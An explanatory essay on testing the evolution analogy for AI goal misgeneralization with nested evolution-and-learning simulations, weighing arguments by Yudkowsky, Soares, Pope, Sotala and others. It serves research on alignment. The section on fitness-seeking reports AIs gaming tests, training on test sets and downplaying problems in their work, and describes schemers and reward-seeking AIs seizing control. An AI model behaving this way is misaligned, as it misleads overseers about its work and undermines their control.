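# Designing simulations of evolution and learning to test arguments about AI goals

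## The evolution argument and the experiments that could test it

The evolution argument, common in writing about AI safety, uses the history of the human species to infer the likely goals of trained AI systems. Natural selection shaped humans by one standard, which was roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on. Yet humans want good food, company and comfort, seldom think about gene copies, and often deliberately avoid having children. Some writers infer that an AI trained to score well on one standard will also come to want something else. Others answer that evolution and AI training differ so much that the comparison teaches little.

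Both sides argue from a single historical case that nobody can rerun, but computer simulations can provide more cases. In such a simulation, selection acts slowly on a population of artificial agents that also learn during their own lives, and the experimenter finds out what the agents end up pursuing. Designing one well requires knowing exactly what the argument claims and which part of biology corresponds to which part of AI training.

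### The argument in six steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, raised the underlying puzzle in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Human brains can plainly work out how actions lead to reproduction, so why did evolution give them any motive except genetic fitness? He turned the puzzle into a warning about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then gave it a chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and told the biology at length in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a text they put online to go with it. Drawn together from these works, the argument goes like this:

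1. Natural selection kept the genes whose carriers left more copies of them, counting copies that relatives passed on. Biologists call this quantity inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Selection could keep only traits that mutation happened to produce and that worked at the time. Simple urges are easier to stumble on than a plan for spreading one's genes, so animals acquired simple urges: squirrels a compulsion to hide nuts, human ancestors a liking for sweet food.
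3. Where these urges arose, following them served fitness. Sweetness went along with nutrition, and nutrition with surviving children.
4. Humans then became clever enough to remake their surroundings, and the urges came apart from fitness. People eat sweets that harm them and use contraception, and learning about genetics has not made them want gene copies instead.
5. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that works out, for each adjustable number in a neural network, which way to nudge it to improve a score, and then nudges them all. This too keeps whatever internal machinery raises the score, and the developers neither choose that machinery nor understand it.
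6. An AI that scores well will therefore probably want things that merely went along with the score in training. The difference may show only when the AI has abilities and options that it lacked in training.

Step 2 explains why selection did not make animals want descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a squirrel could in principle hoard nuts because it wanted descendants. But it would need a brain that represents winter, hunger, mating and the links between them, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any such brain existed. A crude urge to hoard came first, and it worked, though not very well. They cite studies in which squirrels fail to recover 70 percent or more of the nuts they hide.

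The timing in step 4 also matters to Yudkowsky, who points out in *AGI Ruin* that contraception arrived late and in one burst, very fast by the standards of natural selection, along with much other technology, more self-reflection and a stronger influence of culture. Nothing in the preceding tens of thousands of years gave warning. Soares adds in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that understanding does not fix the mismatch. People who would gladly make their beliefs more accurate do not want to replace their enjoyment of a meal with a calculation about reproduction.

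The argument relies on step 5 to extend its claims about biology to AI, and the evidence for that step is thin. Yudkowsky calls human evolution "the only case we know about", and Soares calls it the one real example of intelligence being developed. Yudkowsky argues that the case should repeat because training corrects false beliefs, which produce wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that yields the right behavior in every tested situation, however badly it would do elsewhere. He also expects a search with limited resources to first find solutions that score well without containing the score as a goal. Both claims are about optimization in general, and a simulation can probe them.

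Yudkowsky and Soares also offer flattery as a present-day example. They write that chatbots learned to please users because the training data did not distinguish helping people from getting them to say the answer helped. This is weaker support for the comparison with evolution than it looks. If human raters reward flattery, a flattering AI has learned to do what the score rewards, and the fault may lie in the score. Humans who use contraception, by contrast, score badly on the standard that shaped them.

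The argument's conclusion has weaker and stronger versions. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates the claim that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things, which he hopes nobody disputes, from the claim that a future run by an AI that valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness would not be particularly good. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala summarizes the argument in three lines and rejects even its premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness, which he considers a technically incorrect shorthand.

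### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard names for the distinction between a bad score and a goal that departs from a good score. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system searches internally for options that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. A training procedure does search, through possible settings of a network, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, for example by comparing plans, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's own objective match the training score, and outer alignment is the problem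 of making the training score match what the programmers intended.

Their toy example is an agent that learns to solve mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head skillfully for the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as a base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers, and treat the decision not to have children as a failure of inner alignment. They say in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and present it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Yudkowsky relies on it much more heavily than they do.

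Hubinger and colleagues' terms don't fit simulations of evolution and learning neatly. They call a learned system a mesa-optimizer when training finds it because searching helps with the task. When the task itself is to produce a good optimizer, they call the process meta-optimization. A simulation in which the experimenter gives every agent a learning procedure, and evolution tunes what the agents learn from, is closer to meta-optimization. Because the experimenter supplies the learning procedure, the simulation can't test whether learning would have evolved on its own, but which goals the learning leads to is still an open question.

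### Which part of biology matches which part of training

Step 5 compares natural selection to gradient descent, and much of the dispute over the argument is about whether that comparison is sound. Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human thought) describes two ways to make the comparison.

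One mapping, evolution-as-training, compares evolution to gradient descent training a program to play Pac-Man. Gradient descent edits the program until it plays well, much as evolution edited the human brain, through the genome, until humans reproduced well. In this mapping, a human corresponds to a trained AI model, and modern life to the world in which people use that model.

Byrnes prefers the genome-as-code mapping, in which the genome corresponds to the code an engineer writes to train the Pac-Man player, a human childhood to the training, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained player. Evolution corresponds to the engineers who write that code, not to any part of the training.

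Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, worked out the genome-as-code mapping in the most detail. He divides every existing learning process, in animals or machines, into three levels:

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets how the learning works | Genome: which brain regions exist, how they connect, what triggers reward, how connections change | Training code: the layers of the network, how to compute the loss or reward, how to update the weights |
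| Middle | Stores what the learner has learned | Connectome: the pattern and strength of connections between neurons | Weights: the network's adjustable numbers |
| Bottom | Applies the stored learning to the present situation | Activations: patterns of firing neurons | Activations: numbers the network computes for the current input |

Pope argues that evolution acts on the top level and gradient descent on the middle one. A child does not inherit what its parents learned and has to learn it for itself. So a modern person who loves ice cream is like a model trained from scratch on new data, whereas the argument depends on a case more like an already trained model given new inputs. Pope concludes that the human case provides roughly no evidence about how hard AI systems are to align.

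He makes an exception for circuits that the genome wires up directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. Some of the disagreement over AI stems from a biological dispute about how far this direct wiring extends. Answering CuriousApe11's question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs a procedure for learning within a lifetime. He says Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby belong to a school that gives such learning a smaller role, and guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school. If most human wants come from the genome more or less ready-made, the comparison between evolution and AI training looks much better.

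Neither mapping is right for every AI. Charlie Steiner remarked in the same discussion that future systems may do a lot of learning how to learn, in which case evolution may be a better comparison than human learning. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes comparing AI developers to dog breeders instead, since breeders choose both the surroundings and the traits they reward. Experimenters don't have to choose between these mappings in advance, because they can build a simulation to match each one and see what goals result.

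### The parts of a simulation

A simulated world could contain foods that differ in sweetness and nourishment. Each newborn agent tries foods, receives a signal after each one, and learns to seek out those that gave a strong signal. Some agents inherit a signal that responds to sweetness, and others inherit one that responds to nourishment. Agents that eat more nourishing food leave more offspring. As long as the sweet foods are also the nourishing ones, both kinds of agent eat the same foods and leave equally many offspring, so selection favors neither. If a sweet food with no nourishment is added, the agents with the sweetness signal learn to eat it and leave fewer offspring.

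This sweet-food model contains all the parts that a fuller experiment needs. The *inner loop* is the learning that an agent does within one lifetime. The *outer loop*, here selection, slowly changes what agents are born with, based on how well whole lifetimes go. It selects for *fitness*, here the number of offspring. What an agent is born with is its *inherited specification*. This may include starting weights or a learning rule, but in the sweet-food model it is just a *reward function*, the rule that turns an agent's experiences into the signal that its learning increases. The agent's *policy* is the habit it ends up with, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. The process is called *nested optimization* when the outer loop tunes the starting point or rules of an inner loop that is itself optimizing something.

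A *proxy goal* is something other than fitness that an agent pursues because it correlated with fitness in the environment where its kind evolved. Sweetness is one. Yudkowsky and Soares briefly mention a more striking example from beavers. The sound of running water prompts beavers to plug holes, and in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. They were pursuing quiet, or something close to it, and in an ordinary river pursuing quiet keeps a dam intact.

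*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same division of labor and gives a useful test for reward functions. A reward function is aligned with evolution if maximizing the reward leads to maximizing the agent's fitness. But when many agents evolve together, each one's behavior affects the fitness of the others, so the best-aligned reward function changes as the population changes. The sweet-food model avoids this problem only because its agents do not compete.

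Simulations that nest learning inside evolution date back to at least 1991, when an algorithm called evolutionary reinforcement learning used evolution to set the starting weights of two networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated them. These simulations need a lot of computing because each step of evolution requires simulating whole lifetimes of learning.

### What an experimenter can vary and biology cannot

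Many species have evolved, but only one lineage has produced minds that can understand what fitness is. In Yudkowsky's account, technology, self-reflection and culture broke the old fit between urges and reproduction at about the same time, so we can't tell from human history which of them was responsible, or whether any one alone would have been enough. We also can't tell how much was luck. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that evolution, run twice from around the jellyfish level, would almost certainly not give the same results. Their claim is about which wants appear, not how often some mismatch between wants and reproduction appears. An experimenter can measure both by running the same simulation a hundred times from different random starts.

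An experimenter can also change one feature while keeping the rest fixed. Four features matter most here, because human evolution and neural network training differ, or may differ, in all of them at once.

One is *bandwidth*, the amount of information the outer loop can put into the inherited specification, in total and per generation. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection adds a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of numbers at every step. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the limit, from a single number for the strength of the sweetness reward to a complete set of starting weights.

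Another is *lifetime length*, the number of learning steps an agent takes before the outer loop acts again. With no learning steps, the outer loop shapes the policy directly, and the simulation matches the evolution-as-training mapping. With many steps and little inherited knowledge, it moves toward the genome-as-code mapping. Humans fall at one uncertain point on this scale, and biologists cannot change where.

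The experimenter also controls the environment, whereas human ancestors experienced only one history of environmental changes. The simulated environment can stay fixed for a thousand generations, drift a little in each, or change abruptly after the outer loop has stopped, for example when the experimenter adds a sweet food with no nutritional value.

The last thing to vary is the rule the outer loop uses to change the inherited specification. Natural selection copies specifications, mutates them and discards some. A program can instead calculate how each small change to the specification would affect the results of a lifetime, and adjust the specification accordingly. An experimenter can switch between these rules while keeping the world, the agents and the fitness score the same, a comparison that no lineage on Earth provides.

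## List the readings of the argument and what each predicts

"The evolution analogy" covers at least six different claims, and an experimenter who wants a result that could prove somebody wrong has to separate them first. Suppose someone runs the sweet-food simulation a hundred times, then adds a sweet food with no nourishment, and the agents in forty runs start eating it regularly. Yudkowsky could cite the forty runs as another case of optimization producing the wrong goals. Pope could answer that the agents learned exactly what their inherited signal rewarded. Someone else could point out that the population survived in all hundred runs, and none of the three would dispute the facts.

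From here on, a *mismatch* means that agents pursue something other than fitness, even if the difference doesn't yet cost them any offspring.

### That it can happen, and that it usually does

On the *possibility reading*, strong optimization for a score can produce agents that do not want that score, and humans are the proof. Hubinger and colleagues claim roughly this much, and so do many people who think evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much. One such skeptic, in an online discussion, would still use the human case to answer people who think misalignment is impossible in principle. A misbehaving game-playing program is less convincing to them, because they can always say it was too stupid to understand its real goal.

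Hardly anyone holds the view that such a weak claim refutes. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist named Doomimir disproves the idea that training an agent on a reward gives you an agent that pursues the reward. Simplicia, the optimist, agrees that the idea sounds really dumb and hopes he can persuade anyone who believes it to give it up.

One clear case in a simulation proves the possibility reading. No number of failures to find one refutes it, since the next set-up might produce it. A case is clear only if the outer loop could have settled on the nourishment signal but failed to, and the agents were skilled enough to find nourishing food. If the experimenter gives the agents a sweetness signal and they go on to eat sweets, the case doesn't count, because the outer loop had no part in the outcome.

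Yudkowsky and Soares need much more than this. On the *default reading*, strong optimization usually produces agents that don't want the score, whichever optimizer is used. In a passage of *AGI Ruin* quoted in Byrnes's review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Yudkowsky says he would expect this result from both natural selection and gradient descent, since neither corrects a goal that produces good behavior in every tested case.

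In the sweet-food model, the experimenter's choice of founding agents can determine whether evolution "usually" produces a sweetness signal. Each founder carries either a sweetness signal or a nourishment signal. Neither has an advantage, so chance decides which one eventually takes over, and each signal's probability of doing so equals its starting share. Sweetness therefore wins in about half the runs if half the founders carry it, and in about a tenth if one in ten does. A fair test would let the outer loop assemble reward signals from smaller parts, such as separate taste and smell inputs, and count how often each signal comes up.

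Simplicia's reply to the default reading is that natural selection gives much less feedback than developers can. Selection's only feedback is how many copies a gene leaves, which doesn't show which behavior was responsible, so whatever drives happened to be easiest to build could be enough. Developers can give a network as much correction as they like, and Simplicia thinks that fitting billions of examples of the right output leaves it little room for strange goals.

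Doomimir answers with stories from selective breeding. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae, though one might have expected insects that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbors less productive. Simplicia says these results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought about what the selection was rewarding. Doomimir adds that ancestral humans would also have looked well aligned to anyone checking on them at the time. This seems to me the stronger point, because it applies to any amount of feedback drawn from one kind of environment.

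He makes one exception for the shortest program that does remainder arithmetic correctly on every number up to some enormous limit, which he thinks would probably work beyond the limit too. So even the pessimist accepts that some combinations of optimizer and training data generalize well, and the remaining question is how many do.

A single run in which agents keep the intended goal can't undermine a claim about what usually happens, but results across a family of set-ups can. Suppose agents scored at every bite keep seeking nourishment once sweetness stops predicting it, while agents scored once per lifetime don't. Then "whatever the optimizer" is false, and Yudkowsky would have to narrow his claim to sparse feedback.

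### Goals that hold until something changes

Soares also expects AI abilities at some point to extend suddenly far beyond what training covered, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks that, predictably, the system's alignment will not extend along with them. On the *change reading*, which generalizes this claim, goals look right until the environment or the agent's abilities change.

In the human case both changed together, and Byrnes explains why. Humans learned to generate ideas, keep the ones that made sense and build on them without limit. This gave them physics and medicine, but also ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception, which together made a new environment. Their method of finding things out worked as well there as anywhere, but their old urges had worked only in the old surroundings.

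Sotala objects that people who tell this story are wrong about what selection favored. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. In a population of 100, the gene variant for paleness starts with 120 copies and the variant for darkness with 80. The breeder lets all of the palest moths breed, along with three quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the next generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. Dividing by the starting numbers gives a fitness of 45 for paleness and 32.5 for darkness. Yet it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness, because the breeder wanted pale moths and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeding favored them. The arithmetic stays the same if birds do the choosing. In England, soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and then cleaner air made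 pale ones harder to see again, so what selection favored kept switching.

Sotala thinks we should ask whether humans still pursue the particular things that selection favored, and he thinks they mostly do. He cites a 2022 poll in which only 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any. Foragers also limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, so weighing children against other goods is not new.

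One commenter accepted nearly all of this biology and still found natural selection a reasonable analogy. The commenter argued that moths changed color in whichever direction let them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer to what selection favored than any color is. The target can also move in AI training. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, might have learned a tactic early in training that worked against weak opponents but not against stronger ones. Sotala answered that the rewards in AlphaGo's training pointed towards winning throughout, whereas selection can favor bacteria that make a toxin and later favor those that don't.

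I think the commenter's better point is about drives that don't dictate particular actions. The drive to breathe is hardly separable from breathing, but fear of death and concern for others leave the method open. When people learned how disease works, these same drives led them to eradicate smallpox. An AI's drives could likewise stay fixed while its actions changed radically. Sotala accepts that goals may drift by some unknown amount when circumstances change, and disputes only that human history shows they will drift catastrophically far. The commenter replied that the argument only ever needed the claim Sotala accepts.

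After the empty sweet food arrives, the simulated agents go on seeking sweetness. Sotala could say they kept the goal that selection gave them, and Soares could say their behavior no longer tracks fitness. An experimenter therefore needs to measure both how strongly the agents still pursue what they pursued before and how much fitness they get from it. The change reading predicts that the pursuit stays equally strong while fitness falls, and that fitness falls further when the change is bigger or the agents are more capable. It would count against this reading if more capable agents lost less fitness in a changed world than less capable ones because they noticed that the new food does nothing for them.

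### Two reasons the human case might not carry over

Pope is the main defender of the *level reading*, on which the human mismatch arose because evolution shapes a learning process rather than a mind, so the mismatch is little evidence about training a network's weights. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he repeats that modern humans are a new training run rather than an already trained model in a new setting. He has argued that two learners trained on different data usually differ more than one trained learner does across two kinds of input, so people who confuse the two cases will be too pessimistic about AI.

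Evolution also can't supervise the learning. If a child is picking up a habit that will leave it with fewer descendants, selection can't correct the habit during the child's life. To get a failure by the same mechanism, Pope says, a developer would have to deliberately build a learner whose training signal leaves out what the developer cares about, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from them about car safety.

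In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't see why the inner learner has to be deliberate, or billions of times stronger, when it only has to be strong enough to escape correction. He also isn't reassured by the point about new training runs. If a learner's goals depend so heavily on its data and conditions, then developers who keep training more capable systems on new data by new methods should expect new goals. He adds that if humans had turned out to be deliberate maximizers of their genetic fitness, some people would surely have taken it as good news about AI, so the actual outcome has to count as bad news to some degree.

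Pope replied in terms of probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization causes sharp left turns. As Pope reconstructs him, Soares thinks the human outcome was nearly certain if G is true and very unlikely if G is false. Pope thinks it was nearly certain either way. Someone who starts out giving G a 20 percent chance would, after considering human history, move close to 100 percent using Soares's probabilities but stay at 20 using Pope's. So they disagree only about how likely the human outcome was if G is false.

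Pope reasons the same way about the mismatch in goals. Even if learners did precisely what their training rewarded, modern humans would behave differently from ancestral ones, because they inherited the same learning process but have different experiences. The sweet-food agents are a small example, because they learn normally and still end up eating empty sweets. A larger simulation could measure how often this happens, which no one can do with human history.

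Mowshowitz conceded that he hadn't kept in mind that Pope's three conditions described only failures with the human mechanism. He still holds that differences in mechanism weaken a comparison without voiding it. I agree in principle, but how much they weaken it depends on a number that nobody has measured.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from how engineers work. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* splits the analogy into three parts: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one; the outer algorithm does the real design work, and its human makers don't understand what it produces; and the finished AGI is the inner algorithm alone, which no longer needs the outer one. Byrnes expects AGI to have at most two of these, because learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, and people are good at designing such things by hand.

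He has since proposed a replacement analogy, which *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* retells. In it, an intelligent designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. In this version, the worry applies more to developers the longer they leave a learning system alone.

The level reading predicts that mismatches should be rare when agents don't learn within a lifetime, and should become more common as lifetimes lengthen. It also predicts that agents should go wrong more often in a *fresh-learner test* than in a *frozen test*. In a frozen test, the experimenter stops an agent's learning, changes the environment and watches what the agent does. In a fresh-learner test, a newborn with the same inherited specification learns from scratch in the changed environment. A frozen adult that has never tasted the empty sweet food may walk past it, while a newborn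 with a sweetness signal will learn to love it. The level reading fails if frozen agents go wrong as often as fresh learners, or if agents that never learn show frequent mismatches.

Pope has a second reason for setting the human case aside, and it could be right even if the level reading is wrong. On the *missing-concept reading*, the mismatch arose because ancestral humans had no idea of genetic fitness to value. Selection could not favor brain circuits that attached reward to a concept no brain contained. Biologists gave inclusive fitness its name only in 1964. Pope compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape its fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. AI systems, by contrast, meet plenty of material about human values during training. (Whether a genome could aim rewards at a learned concept at all is a separate difficulty.)

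The objection that people now have the concept and don't care doesn't affect Pope's claim, because in humans the concept arrived after the reward circuits were in place, and there is no human case of the concept coming first. The blogger Dynomight illustrates the objection in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, which describes writing a post on how contingent and grubby human goals look from the outside and finding that this changed the pull of those goals by "essentially zero".

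A simulation can supply the missing concept by giving agents a gauge that shows how many offspring a given food will lead to. Some runs would include the gauge from the first generation, some would add it only after evolution has stopped, and some would leave it out. The missing-concept reading predicts that mismatches become rare only with the early gauge. In some runs, the gauge should use some of the agents' energy, since a brain able to represent fitness takes a lot of energy to run. One of Sotala's commenters remarks that a dragonfly that could think about fitness would probably do worse as a dragonfly. If agents with an early gauge that uses little energy still pursue sweetness, then a missing concept did not cause the mismatches.

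### Did evolution fail at all?

On the *success reading*, evolution did well by its own measure, so the example supports optimism. The other readings share the premise that it did badly. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Jacob Cannell, 2023) measures a species' success by something like the number of copies of its genes, and by that measure humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Cannell argues that if intelligence tended to break the link to reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped reproducing, and we find none. He allows that this evidence is a little biased, since we would not be here to look if our own ancestors had gone that way. He doesn't think condom use undermines his case, because evolution relied on many motives across many individuals and the total number of gene copies still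 rose.

A critic in the comments objected that selection favors genes that increase their *share* of the population, rather than totals. Suppose carriers of a gene A leave 5 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction, by 10 percent in all once everyone carries it. Gene A spreads until every individual has it. Each then leaves 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 times as many offspring as before the gene appeared, so a population that was just replacing itself now shrinks by 5.5 percent a generation. A gene B with the opposite effects would die out even though it helps everyone. Another commenter offered to change their mind if Cannell could show, for example in a simulation, that B spreads. Cannell replied that selection between groups and species protects against genes like A. The first critic granted that selection comes closer to favoring totals while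 a species has room to grow.

Another reply is that one history fits many possible objectives. Everything that has happened so far is consistent with evolution optimizing for copies of genes in physical DNA, and also with an objective that counts copies inside an accurate computer simulation. If people someday uploaded their minds and dropped DNA, evolution would have succeeded by the second objective and failed completely by the first. Cannell considers such futures speculation, not evidence, which is fair, but his optimism about AI is also a claim about the future.

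Dynomight split fitness into seven subgoals taken from psychology, including staying fed, gaining status, finding a mate and raising children, and gave each a made-up mark for how strongly modern people still pursue it. The marks average 8.2, from 6 for having friends and family to 10 for status. But the best way to spread your genes today is probably to donate sperm or eggs as often as clinics allow. One Dutch man may have 1,000 children this way, yet almost nobody wants to do it. Dynomight concludes that people kept the subgoals but that dividing fitness into those subgoals failed. This looks right to me, and it explains how Cannell and Soares can disagree so much about the same species.

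In a simulation the experimenter writes the fitness function, so part of this argument no longer applies. They still have to decide beforehand whether to compare the agents' fitness with that of their ancestors or with the best that the new environment allows. The success reading predicts that populations of good learners will outgrow populations of poor ones and survive when conditions change. That reading is wrong if the good learners regularly die out. If they thrive, Cannell has a point about survival, though the result would be weak evidence about what the agents want.

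### Agents that want the score itself

Pursuing fitness, treated above as the good outcome, may not be good for an AI developer, because a training score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses *fitness-seeking* to mean a family of misaligned motives centered on doing well in training and evaluation. A fitness-seeker might want high reward on its current task, or reinforcement for each action, or to be the model that the company deploys. These goals are simple and work across every training task, and an AI that has one doesn't need to reason from an unrelated aim to the conclusion that it should score well.

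Redwood Research already sees signs of this in current AIs, which routinely write code that only passes the specific tests, train on the test set and play down problems in their work. The behavior is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly looks like fitness-seeking. The older fear was of a *schemer*, an AI with an ambitious long-term goal that behaves well until it can take control. A fitness-seeker, by contrast, is easy to satisfy, has little reason to cooperate with other copies of itself, and tends to get caught. Redwood still expects fitness-seekers to cause trouble by doing work that looks good where people can check it and is poor elsewhere. It also worries that their motives could become more ambitious during use, and that a capable enough fitness-seeker would seize control to secure its reward.

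This fits poorly with what either side of the evolution dispute expected. Pope wrote in 2023 that optimizing a network on some objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. His main example was that language models predict text without wanting to. The new cases come from systems that score points by completing tasks, so he may have been right about text prediction. On the default reading, agents usually *don't* want the score. If fitness-seeking is the usual result, Yudkowsky and Soares will have been wrong about the goal but right that developers don't get what they want.

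An experimenter could easily mistake fitness-seeking for success. An agent that wants offspring and an agent that wants a high number on the offspring counter will both ignore the sweet food with no nutritional value, so both will appear well aligned. To tell them apart, the experimenter can add a lever that raises the counter without producing offspring. The lever should appear only after the last round of selection, because otherwise selection will favor agents that pull it.

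### What each variation could show

The most useful experiments are those for which two readings predict opposite results. For example, if agents don't learn during their lives, so that the outer loop shapes the policy directly, the default reading predicts that mismatches stay common, while the level reading predicts that they nearly vanish. Both predictions are about how often mismatches happen, so a well-run set of counterexamples could refute either reading. The missing-concept reading can be refuted in the same way if agents have an early gauge of fitness. Simulations can support the possibility reading but can't refute it. A few cells below are marked "no bearing", mostly because the reading doesn't cover the feature that the experimenter varies.

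| Reading | More bandwidth | Longer lifetimes | Changed environment | Gradients in place of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Support: one clear mismatch. Weaken: nothing | Support: one clear mismatch. Weaken: nothing |
| Default | Support: mismatches stay common. Weaken: they become rare | Support: common at every length, including zero. Weaken: rare over a wide range | Support: most runs reveal a mismatch. Weaken: most agents still pursue fitness | Support: common under both rules. Weaken: common under only one |
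| Change | No bearing by itself | Support: abler agents lose more fitness after a change. Weaken: they lose less | Support: high fitness before, low after, with the old goals intact. Weaken: fitness holds up | No bearing by itself |
| Level | Support: mismatches fall as agents inherit more of the policy. Weaken: they persist when agents inherit all of it | Support: rare at zero, then rising. Weaken: just as common at zero | Support: fresh learners go wrong more than frozen agents. Weaken: no gap | Support: little difference if both rules shape the same thing. Weaken: a large difference |
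| Missing-concept | Support: mismatches fall once the reward can refer to fitness. Weaken: they don't | Support: rare where agents live long enough to learn the concept while evolution continues. Weaken: no change | Support: an early gauge protects agents after the change. Weaken: it doesn't | No bearing |
| Success | No bearing | Support: good learners outgrow poor ones. Weaken: their populations collapse | Support: populations keep growing. Weaken: they shrink or die out | No bearing |

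## Build the basic simulation

To run any of these comparisons, an experimenter has to choose an environment, a fitness score, an inner learner, what newborns will inherit, and a way of picking parents. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put all five choices into one formula. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. They wanted to explain why animals play and explore when it brings them no food, and they proposed judging a reward function by how well its owner's whole life goes:

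$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \{F(h)\}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $h$ is the history of one lifetime: everything the agent observed and did.
- $F(h)$ is the fitness of that lifetime, a single number.
- $\langle A(r_A), E \rangle$ means that agent $A$ lives in environment $E$ and learns from the reward function $r_A$. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", because the same agent can have a lucky or an unlucky life in the same place.
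- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The right-hand one averages over possible lives in one environment, and the left-hand one over environments drawn from the distribution $P(E)$.
- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions that the agent's design allows.
- $\arg\max$ picks the reward function with the highest average fitness, and $r_A^*$ is the winner.

This formula describes nested optimization, with the agent's learning as the inner loop and the $\arg\max$ as the outer loop. It doesn't specify how the outer loop searches, so the simulation can use mutation and selection or try every reward function in turn. Because the learner $A$ is fixed, $r_A^*$ is the best reward function for that learner, and another learner may need a different one.

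Singh and colleagues require $\mathcal{R}_A$ to include a function that rewards exactly what adds to fitness. The winner can therefore never do worse than this fitness-based reward, and may do better. So even an outer loop that works perfectly can give agents a reward for something other than fitness. In one simulated world in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), for instance, the best reward penalized thirst although drinking added nothing to fitness. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) explains when this happens. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values things that help it have descendants, such as eating.

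Suppose the evolved agents care about sweetness. If agents with the fitness-based reward would have left more offspring, the outer loop missed a better reward, and a longer search might find it. If they would have left fewer, sweetness was the better reward for that learner, and a longer search won't help. An experimenter can tell these cases apart only by also running agents with the fitness-based reward.

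### The environment and the fitness score

The distribution $P(E)$ determines what each loop can discover. Singh and colleagues expect the reward function to capture what stays the same across lifetimes, and the agent's own learning to capture what holds only within its lifetime. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, makes the same division for real animals: evolution has established that food is good, but only the individual knows where the food is. A simulated world needs some facts that carry over from parents' lives to children's, because otherwise no inherited reward can help, and some that don't, because otherwise there is little reason to learn.

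The experimenter should write down $F$ before the first run and not change it afterward. Whether agents show a mismatch depends on $F$, and almost any behavior is ideal by some measure. Agents that gorge on sweets with no nutritional value, for example, are ideal if $F$ counts sweets eaten. Someone who picks $F$ after watching the agents can therefore find a mismatch or not, as they choose. $F$ also has to be independent of how the agents learn. Many learners count distant rewards for less than immediate ones, but Singh and colleagues treat this as a property of the agent, so a meal late in life adds as much to $F$ as an early one.

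Researchers with other aims often change the score during training. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* trained some populations with an evolution strategy, which tries many random settings of a network and shifts toward those that scored well. At first the score was the total size of an agent's family over time. Once the agents could survive and reproduce, it became the family's size at the end of a 500-step episode. This is a sensible way to get capable agents, but if their goals had turned out strange, it would have been unclear which score to compare them with.

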